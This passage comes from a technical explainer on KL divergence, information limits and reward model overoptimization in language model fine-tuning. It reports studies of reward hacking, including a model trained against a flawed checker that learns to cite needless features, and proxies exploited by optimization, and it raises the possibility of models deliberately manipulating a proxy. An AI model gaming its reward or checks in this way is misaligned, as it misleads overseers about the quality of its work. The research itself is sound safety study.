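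Schulman limits the claim to this family of algorithms, known as policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more per episode. Richer feedback also raises the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry up to 17,600. The second figure assumes that every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is equally likely. Real text typically carries one bit per token, so the comments would carry about 1,000 bits, and not all of them would concern the quality of the answer.

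These counts make the success of reinforcement learning surprising. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that the training works even though a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to receive a single score. Pretraining seems much better matched to the size of the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of parameter storage for each token of its training data, roughly what it would need to learn everything in the text. Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning uses its few bits to choose among things the base model can already do. Control theorists have also studied how much a few well-chosen bits can achieve.

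### Touchette and Lloyd's bound

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compared two kinds of controller. A blind controller chooses its action without looking at the system, and a sighted one can look first. They measured success by how much entropy the controller removes, which means how much more predictable it makes the system's state. If *X* is the state beforehand and *C* is the controller's action, then

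$$\Delta H_{\text{sighted}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X; C).$$

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without observing the switch, the controller can't change those odds. If it observes the switch first, it can make sure the switch ends up off, so one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy.

The proof, which Touchette and Lloyd developed further in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), treats each action separately. When a sighted controller takes a particular action, it acts like a blind controller that always takes that action, but from a narrower range of starting states. Averaged over actions, it therefore removes no more entropy than the best blind controller could from some starting distribution. The narrowing accounts for the other term, *I*(*X*; *C*).

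The post *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the bound with a guessing game. A computer picks a secret string of five bits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its secret string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the secret bits first:

| Secret bits seen | Entropy removed | Limit from the bound |
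|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.36 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 0.89 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | 2.17 bits | 5 bits |
| 5 | 5.00 bits | 6 bits |

The common summary of the theorem, one bit of control per bit of observation, is true of the total but not of each bit. The fifth bit observed removes 2.83 bits of entropy by itself.

The blind term also needs care, because it is the most entropy that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, including ones that never occur. Suppose the secret string is one of two equally likely strings, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. A player who sees the string removes one bit of entropy. The best blind player adds 2.48 bits, so one observed bit makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds, because a blind player who started with a known string would add no entropy,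 so the blind term is zero.

The theorem covers only one step, but training takes thousands. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several steps very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategy stays within the sum of the information gathered at each step. Other strategies may exceed this sum because the sum leaves out what earlier measurements contribute to later actions.

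### How much one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth asked how many extra bits of optimization a system can perform after observing one more bit. To make the question precise, Wentworth imagined giving the system a randomly chosen goal and counting how many bits about that goal someone could recover from the outcome alone. In the switch example, a blind system can't make the outcome reflect its goal, while a sighted one can set the switch to on or off as the goal requires. One observed bit therefore raises the count from zero to one. Wentworth conjectured that each additional bit observed allows at most one additional bit of optimization.

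The conjecture is false. Wentworth's counterexample, built on suggestions from Yair Halberstadt, is a channel that transmits a million-bit message only if the sender enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds so rarely that the average is about a billionth of a bit per attempt, while a sender who knows it transmits the full million. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) concludes that the number of bits unlocked can be arbitrarily large, since the message behind the password can be any length.

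A single observed bit can have a similar effect. Suppose a channel transmits a 20-bit number, but on each use it randomly accepts either only even numbers or only odd ones, and outputs zero for the rest. A sender who knows which kind it will accept can transmit 19 bits per use, while one who doesn't know gets through half the time and averages about 10. Wentworth expects that one bit can do little more than double what a system could achieve without it, since a system that can't observe the bit can guess it and be right half the time. Fifty bits could then multiply the total by about 2<sup>50</sup>, as the password does.

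This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their blind controller may start from any distribution, including one where the password is known, whereas Wentworth's blind sender faces a random password every time.

One commenter found the password example artificial, because someone has to build the lock and put something valuable behind it. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process takes few bits and lets people make enormous amounts of fertilizer and explosives. The first commenter answered that this is knowledge of the laws of nature, which apply everywhere, rather than of the state of one system. The lock seems less artificial for language models than in physics, because pretraining has already built a large range of behaviors, and a few bits of feedback may be enough to select one.

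### What happens to divergence over a distance

A model's outputs affect what people do, which affects other things in turn. Wentworth also argued that the number of bits of optimization cannot increase along such a chain. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that putting two distributions through the same process never increases the divergence between them.

The proof calculates one divergence in two ways. Let *A* be the model's output and *M* some later consequence, and compare the world with the optimized policy to the world with the reference. If the world responds to any given output in the same way in both cases, the divergence of *A* and *M* together is just the divergence of *A*. It also equals the divergence of *M* plus whatever divergence remains in *A* once *M* is known. Since that remainder is never negative,

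$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A).$$

Suppose an outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference, and the optimized model makes it certain. The outcome has diverged by about 30 bits, so the model's outputs must have diverged by at least that much.

In a discussion of the claim, one reader applied it to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. Over an hour, a player chooses 36 million bits, so anything the player can reliably make happen must have a probability of at least 1 in 2<sup>36,000,000</sup> under random inputs. Other readers objected that random inputs are the wrong reference, because a game without a player receives no inputs. With no input as the reference, pressing a single key gives an infinite divergence, and the inequality no longer limits anything.

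Another reader pointed out that a few lines of code, a small divergence in outputs, could start up a superintelligence that reshaped the world. The reply was that whoever sent those lines could only steer the world toward outcomes that were already fairly likely. The inequality is consistent with this, because random typing would also have produced those lines with some small probability, and the same consequences would have followed. The inequality limits how improbable a consequence can be but doesn't measure how much it matters.

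The inequality is also useful for measurement, because sorting outputs into categories is a form of processing. Suppose the reference gives four replies, A to D, with 25% probability each, and training changes these to 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is 0.28 bits. An evaluator who records only whether the reply was A or B sees 50% both before and after training, and so measures zero divergence. An evaluator who records whether it was A or C sees a change from 50% to 80%, and measures the full 0.28 bits. Grouping replies preserves the full divergence when training multiplies the probability of every reply in a group by the same factor, which here is 1.6 for A and C and 0.4 for B and D.

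Apart from sampling error, a coarse view of the outputs can therefore only understate divergence. If an evaluator knows only how often a model refuses requests, the divergence in refusals is a lower bound on the divergence in the full replies, which may be large even when the refusal rate barely changes. The inequality also requires that everything after the output respond to it in the same way, whichever model produced it. If people trust a new model more because of its name, the consequences can diverge even when the outputs don't.

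### Why feedback doesn't limit divergence

For best-of-*n*, the information that feedback supplies does limit the divergence. The selected reply is one of *n* that the reference model generated, so no reply can become more than *n* times as likely as it was under that model. The divergence is therefore at most log₂ *n* bits, which is also the information needed to specify which draw was selected. For 16 draws this limit is 4 bits, while the divergence itself is at most 2.65 bits.

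Training can make a model diverge from the original by more bits than the feedback supplies. Suppose a developer prepares one model that answers only in Finnish and another that answers only in Korean, and each diverges from the original by 1,000 bits per reply. If a single pass/fail test decides which one to release, the feedback supplies one bit, far less than the released model's divergence.

An information limit does hold for a different reference. If the test was equally likely to go either way, compare the released model with an even mixture of the two candidates. The mixture gives every reply at least half the probability that the released model does, so the divergence is at most one bit. More generally, let *F* be all the feedback, *P<sub>F</sub>* the policy that results from it, and *P̄* the average of the policies that all possible feedback would have produced. For a reply *Y* from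 the trained policy, with the other random choices in training held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_F \,\|\, \bar P)\big] = I(F; Y) \le H(F).$$

10,000 pass/fail scores limit the average divergence to 10,000 bits, but only when divergence is measured from the policy that training would produce on average across the scores it might receive. Running that reference would mean repeating the training with every possible set of scores. The starting model is a much more practical reference, but the formula doesn't limit divergence from it.

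Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't provide a useful check either. It says a controller can reduce entropy by at most the amount achievable without feedback plus the information that feedback supplies. The proof still works if a rise in divergence from a fixed reference replaces the fall in entropy. But a developer can overwrite a model's parameters without seeing any scores, so the divergence achievable without feedback is already enormous.

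Divergence also depends on the settings of the training algorithm. In the earlier coin example, halving the KL penalty raised the divergence from 0.53 to 0.90 bits without adding any information about the reward.

Noise can raise divergence without any feedback. Adding random numbers to a model's parameters changes its outputs, and enough noise will reduce its replies to nonsense. If the reference coin lands heads 90% of the time and noise makes it fair, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Training on scores decided by coin flips also moves the parameters, even though the scores contain no information about which answers are good. Schulman's limit would still allow one bit per attempt, because each score has an entropy of one bit. A divergence far above the information received therefore doesn't prove a measurement error, but it might be a reason to check whether some of the change was noise.

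### Compressing a fine-tuning update

The number of stored bits depends on what the file has to preserve. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) requires a file from which a decoder, fixed in advance, can reconstruct the trained model completely. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) required only that the file preserve the model's behavior, and asked how far they could compress an update before that behavior got worse.

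They trained LoRA adapters on models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, then compressed each one by rounding its values and, for the smallest files, removing parts of it. After each compression, they reloaded the adapter and measured the model's loss on text it hadn't trained on. If *L*₀ is the loss without the adapter, *L*<sub>full</sub> the loss with the uncompressed adapter and *L<sub>r</sub>* the loss after compression to *r* bits per value, the share of the improvement that survives is

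$$\frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

The behavioral rate is the smallest *r* at which this share is at least 90%. It depends on the compression method, so a better method might produce a smaller file.

How far an update moved the model's predictions, as measured by divergence, was a poor guide to the behavioral rate, which measures how much storage the update needed. Across 24 training setups on Mistral-7B, forward KL (conventionally written with the reference first) had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of bits the adapter saved in predicting new text. But the bits saved had a weak negative correlation with the behavioral rate (−0.31).

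The amount of information in the training data didn't consistently predict the behavioral rates either. David and colleagues built artificial datasets whose labels followed rules containing a known amount of information, from 4 to 512 bits, and the rates did not simply increase with that amount. With ordinary math problems, the rate rose with the number of distinct examples when the amount of training stayed the same, but this pattern didn't carry over from one kind of data to another.

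Adapters trained on the same data also needed different amounts of storage on different base models. Preserving 90% of the improvement in math took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model already specialized in math. For adapters of about 40 million values, the totals are roughly 17 million and 42 million bits.

Reproducing the adapter's parameters more accurately did not guarantee keeping more of its improvement. Of two methods compared at about one bit per value, the slightly more accurate one kept only 3% of the improvement, while the other kept 86%. The more accurate method had deleted rows whose removal added little numerical error but changed behavior a lot.

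The best predictor was how small a number the researchers could multiply the whole update by before the improvement disappeared. A rule based on this predicted the behavioral rate of 42 adapters on five base models with a typical error of 0.07 bits per value. The researchers devised the rule after measuring those rates, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Storing fewer bits sometimes gave a better model. In one experiment, David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%, above the original model. Most of the damage was in the strongest components of the update, which compression weakened. When the researchers kept only the strongest component, accuracy was 39.6% at 16 bits per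 value and 81.4% at one bit. Most of that improvement came from the coarse rounding weakening the component, since scaling down the 16-bit version worked nearly as well. The researchers had corrupted the training data on purpose, and they don't know whether the errors in ordinary fine-tuning are concentrated in the same way.

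## Finding the point where more optimization lowers true quality

The deliberately corrupted update that David and colleagues studied helped the model at reduced strength but greatly harmed it at full strength. Similarly, in ordinary training against a learned reward model, true reward rises to a peak and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before it reaches that peak, and fitted curves that predict where the peak will be.

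### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

The 6-billion-parameter reward model that replaced human judges also labeled the training data for the proxies. The policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the large reward model marked the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and trained the proxies on the rest.

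They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with both the proxy and the large model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the true reward to a standard deviation of one. A true reward of 0.9 therefore means an improvement of 0.9 standard deviations over the starting policy's average.

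Results for single prompts are erratic, and smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored replies to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy reward to 0.90 but lowered the true reward to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored well on both.

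### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Here *a* describes how quickly true reward improves, and *b* describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts that improvement. Each combination of method and proxy has its own *a* and *b*.

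The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives *a*/2*b* as the maximum score, but this is the value of *d* at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = e^{2(a/b - 1)}, \qquad R^* = b\, e^{a/b - 1}.$$

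Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1 for best-of-*n*. The true reward peaks at 0.9 when *d* = 3, where the divergence is 9 nats, or 13 bits. Since the divergence of best-of-*n* is about ln *n* − 1 nats, the peak comes when ln *n* is about 10, or *n* is near 22,000. These coefficients assume divergence is measured in nats, and in bits they would be 0.50 and 0.069.

The next table adds an example for reinforcement learning, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.25. The coefficients are again invented for illustration.

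| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the peak | 9 nats (13 bits) | 16.4 nats (23.7 bits) |
| True reward at the peak | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Divergence at which true reward is back to zero | 36 nats | 122 nats |

The best-of-*n* peak is very flat. Keeping the best of about 180 replies gives 90% of the maximum improvement at less than half the divergence reached at the peak. Losing the whole improvement would take about 10<sup>16</sup> draws per prompt, which is far too many to be practical. Reinforcement learning can easily reach 122 nats, so overshooting is a more realistic risk there.

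The reinforcement learning peak is also harder to locate, because its formula has *a*/*b* in an exponent, which magnifies small errors in the fit. If *b* is 10% lower than expected, the best-of-*n* peak moves from 9 to 11 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 16 to 28.

The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln *d* with ln(1 + *d*), which fixes the slope but predicts later results much worse. They also tried a power of *d*, which needs a third coefficient. The best fits used very small powers, which nearly reproduce the logarithm.

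A formula that fits existing data may fail on new data, so Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using only results up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then tested it with up to 60,000 replies per prompt (10 nats), and it predicted the new results accurately. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

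They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually rises roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line fits poorly.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for every proxy, while *b* fell as the proxy grew, so the formula predicts that a larger proxy reaches its peak after more optimization and at a higher true quality. These patterns make it possible to estimate the peak for a proxy of one size from experiments on proxies of other sizes.

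More training data also helped, though the coefficients followed no such clean trend. Proxies of every size barely did better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust, whether size or data produced that loss.

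Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. This was surprising because one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy faster. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

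### Why gains grow at most like the square root of divergence

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that *d* sets a ceiling on improvement. The proof can start from the identity for exponential reweighting, in which λ sets the strength of the reweighting and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Because a policy's divergence from the reweighted reference is never negative, λ times the policy's average reward is at most its divergence from the original reference plus ln *Z*. Now suppose that rewards under the reference have mean μ and light tails, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then ln *Z* is at most λμ + λ²σ²/2, and

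$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda \sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive λ. The tightest limit comes from setting λ to √(2*D*<sub>KL</sub>)/σ, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mu \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Doubling the ceiling therefore requires four times the divergence, and no training algorithm can avoid this. At 9 nats the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations. The best-of-*n* example gained only 0.9 there, because much of its divergence went into raising the proxy score rather than true quality. The reinforcement learning curve in the example exceeds the ceiling at divergences below about 0.0015 nats, which is another reason to distrust the curve near zero.

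If rewards have fatter tails, the ceiling can include an extra term proportional to the divergence. A higher ceiling would be desirable for true reward, but if the fat tail comes from the proxy's errors, the additional proxy reward does not improve true quality.

The square root explains the rise in true reward, but neither it nor random noise in the proxy explains the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise follow bell curves, then true reward rises by a fixed share of each gain in proxy reward. With equal variances, the share is one half. More optimization therefore never lowers true reward in this case. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every length in its data.

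Mroueh derives this decline in the upper bound on true reward by assuming that the proxy overestimates true reward by an amount that grows with divergence. The upper bound is then a square root term minus a linear term, much like *d*(*a* − *bd*), and eventually falls. The resemblance isn't exact, since the linear term uses the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. The result also depends mostly on the assumption, so the proof shows how a decline can happen, but not that a given proxy will cause one.

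### The KL penalty and its removal from large training runs

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths and found no real benefit, even though true reward falls when divergence gets too large. A penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't change its true reward there. It also made the policy settle at a lower divergence, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping the run early.

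They warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and later evidence supports the warning. Shah and colleagues found that results also depend on how the software applies the penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues found that they depend on whether developers reset the penalty's reference.

Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty, for a different reason. *DAPO* (2025), on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. The system's reward came from a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Training raised a 32-billion-parameter base model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The paper's step-by-step comparison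 of its techniques doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that the Skywork-OR1 team tested a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference, and its competition scores barely improved after that. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported large gains. In machine translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that the penalty limited the length of replies but not the improvement in quality.

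Removing the penalty is common but far from universal. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examined 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that 4 removed it. TRL, an open-source training library, made removal the default.

Results differ when the reward is weaker. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained models using their own confidence as the reward, with no check on whether answers were right. The strength of the penalty made little difference on math problems, which resembled the training tasks, but a large difference on coding tasks, which did not. This suggests that developers can drop the penalty more safely when a reliable checker supplies the reward. They can still log the divergence if they drop the penalty.

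### Optimizing in repeated rounds

Developers can also replace the proxy as the policy moves. They collect new comparisons on the current policy's replies, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the distances add up, and *a* and *b* stay the same. The total is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

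Compared with a single round, this adds *bd* ln *k*. In the reinforcement learning example above, covering the distance to the original peak in four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.01 to 2.42. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. It must fail eventually because the predicted gain grows without limit. With more than about 105 rounds, the prediction for this example would exceed Mroueh's ceiling.

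In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In the first round, true reward collapsed to negative values at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences. The best method trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

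These gains have a different source from those in the formula. The policy restarted each round, so the distances did not accumulate, and the coefficients changed because each round's proxy was better than the last. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Each round was long enough to overoptimize, and the damaged policy had become too predictable to recover through exploration. A developer who plans to continue from the same policy should therefore stop each round before true reward peaks.

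### Do the curves hold for direct preference methods?

Direct preference optimization and similar methods have no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious that they should overoptimize in the same way as methods that do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the constraint on divergence. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

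For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Under the looser constraints, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall and the use of *d*, but don't show which formula is right.

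The smallest policy diverged the most and started to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods, IPO. Direct methods use the policy's own probabilities as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same divergence.

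Within each model size, neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs was clearly related to its win rate, so these statistics were almost no help in predicting when more optimization would lower quality.

### How much divergence a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

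$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

The *K* part is Mroueh's ceiling. The ln *M* part comes from a simplified model in which each possible reply has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* replies and gives no information about any others. However someone uses the comparisons, they can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M* replies, whose true reward is about σ√(2 ln 2*M*) above average.

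The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. If the policy diverges further than the data justifies, it learns nothing more of use from the data and is more likely to exploit the proxy's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward that each proxy could reach through best-of-*n*, with up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, these functions of *M* explained the following shares of the variation in peak reward:

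| Function of *M* | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln *M*) | 99.2% |
| ln *M* | 99.0% |
| √*M* | 80.3% |
| *M* | 57.1% |

The first two were nearly tied for this proxy. For the larger proxies, √(ln *M*) had a small but statistically significant advantage when the comparisons contained no noise. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted replies exponentially instead of picking the best one.

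The experiment strongly supports the claim that the peak's height grows slowly with data, but it leaves the recommended divergence less certain. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, but they took the rule for choosing *K* from the theory. That rule also includes an unknown factor for how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt. Larger datasets in the experiment covered more prompts as well as more comparisons, so the results don't separate the two effects. The true rewards did not follow bell curves exactly, and the researchers did not train any policies by reinforcement learning. In the formula, the gain levels off once *K* exceeds ln *M*, so the formula can't be used to predict how fast true reward falls after the peak.

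### When the true reward is exactly computable

All the experiments above use one model to judge another, so part of the decline might come from flaws in the judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removes this doubt by using a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, and cites the features that decided it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features really mattered in each.

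The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against several flawed checkers and, for comparison, against the exact one. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowers the score on this test, so the model learned to cite eight when three were enough. Its proxy reward reached 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact reward raised true reward to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

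Another checker tested only whether the model stated the right decision. The model earned full marks almost immediately, then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, and its true reward ended slightly lower, at 0.714. Some flaws did no harm, including one checker's failure to distinguish between certain closely related features.

These runs began from the same model, used the same task and lasted the same number of steps. Whether true reward rose, fell or stalled depended on what the checker failed to detect. Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict this before training by measuring how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the type of failure but did not reliably predict its size. The checker that rewarded extra citations did damage in all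 ten repeats, but the amount varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

### What someone has to measure

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed why training logs can't reveal the peak. Let *p* be the share of answers that a checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training raises acceptance from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has improved by 20 percentage points, but correct answers have fallen from 54% to 48%. Correctness falls whenever

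$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The logs contain *p* but not *q*. Suppose two worlds differ only in which of the accepted answers are really correct. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training runs and their logs are identical. A monitor that reads only those logs can't distinguish the two worlds, even if it has every gradient, every probability and the KL divergence from the run. Moya and colleagues conclude that some correctness labels must come from outside the training process.

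To find the peak for a particular system, someone needs:

- a fixed reference model and a fixed set of prompts that represent the intended use;
- outputs from several points along the optimization, some of them well past the expected peak;
- the KL divergence at each point, in stated units;
- true-quality scores for those outputs, from people or checks that played no part in training the proxy.

For best-of-*n*, one pool of replies is enough to estimate the whole curve. Draw *N* replies to a prompt and sort them from lowest to highest proxy reward, with true rewards *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*N*</sub>. For any *n* up to *N*, an unbiased estimate of the true reward is

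$$\hat{R}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, y_i.$$

The fraction is the probability that reply *i* wins when *n* replies are drawn at random from the pool, which requires the other *n* − 1 to rank below it. When *n* is large, low-ranked replies have almost no weight, so human judges can skip most of them. This shortcut doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where each saved checkpoint needs its own outputs and scores.

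Finding the exact peak requires scoring many replies. In the earlier best-of-*n* example, the true reward is 0.87 at *n* = 1,000 and 0.90 at the peak near 22,000. If the true rewards of single replies have a standard deviation of one, it takes about 7,600 scored replies at each point to show that these differ by two standard errors. Such a small difference hardly matters in practice, so it is usually more useful to find a range that gives most of the benefit and stop near its lower end.

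Fitting one of the two formulas reduces the amount of scoring needed, because each has only two coefficients. A sensible check is to fit the curve without the points at the highest divergence and see whether it predicts them. If it doesn't, it shouldn't be used to extrapolate further. Human scores also contain errors. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be good, and a curve fitted to human scores would miss that part of the decline.

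### Why a fitted peak doesn't carry over to a new proxy

The coefficients describe how a particular proxy fails under a particular method, so replacing the proxy means fitting them again. Suppose a developer finds the best-of-*n* peak at 9 nats, adopts this as a limit, and later switches to a proxy with the same *a* but a different *b*:

| *b* for the new proxy | New peak | True reward at the new peak | True reward at the old limit of 9 nats |
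|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36 nats | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 9 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 4 nats | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 2.25 nats | 0.45 | 0 |

A policy that stays within the old limit misses a quarter of the possible gain with a more robust proxy, and it still loses all of its improvement with the least robust one.

The training method also affects how high true reward gets. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared several methods on a matched benchmark. The highest true reward was 1.20 with PPO, 1.27 with GRPO, and 1.43 with the paper's own method, which hedges against errors in the learned reward. With a more pessimistic kind of hedging, it was only 0.79.

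A fitted peak may still apply when only the policy changes, since the two policies that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at nearly the same divergence. But both policies came from the same model family and were tested with the same proxy and prompts. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They expected that the curves could fail completely for a model capable of doing so, and advised caution in extrapolating from them.

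## Comparing optimization across methods and models

In any system, ten bits of divergence means that a single reply from the optimized policy gives, on average, ten bits of evidence that it came from that policy and not the reference. But two policies that each diverge by ten bits may have undergone very different amounts of optimization, and one may be much closer to the point where true reward starts to fall.

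### Reinforcement learning against best-of-*n*

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* in their experiments. They therefore conclude that KL divergence works well for tracking optimization within one method but shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

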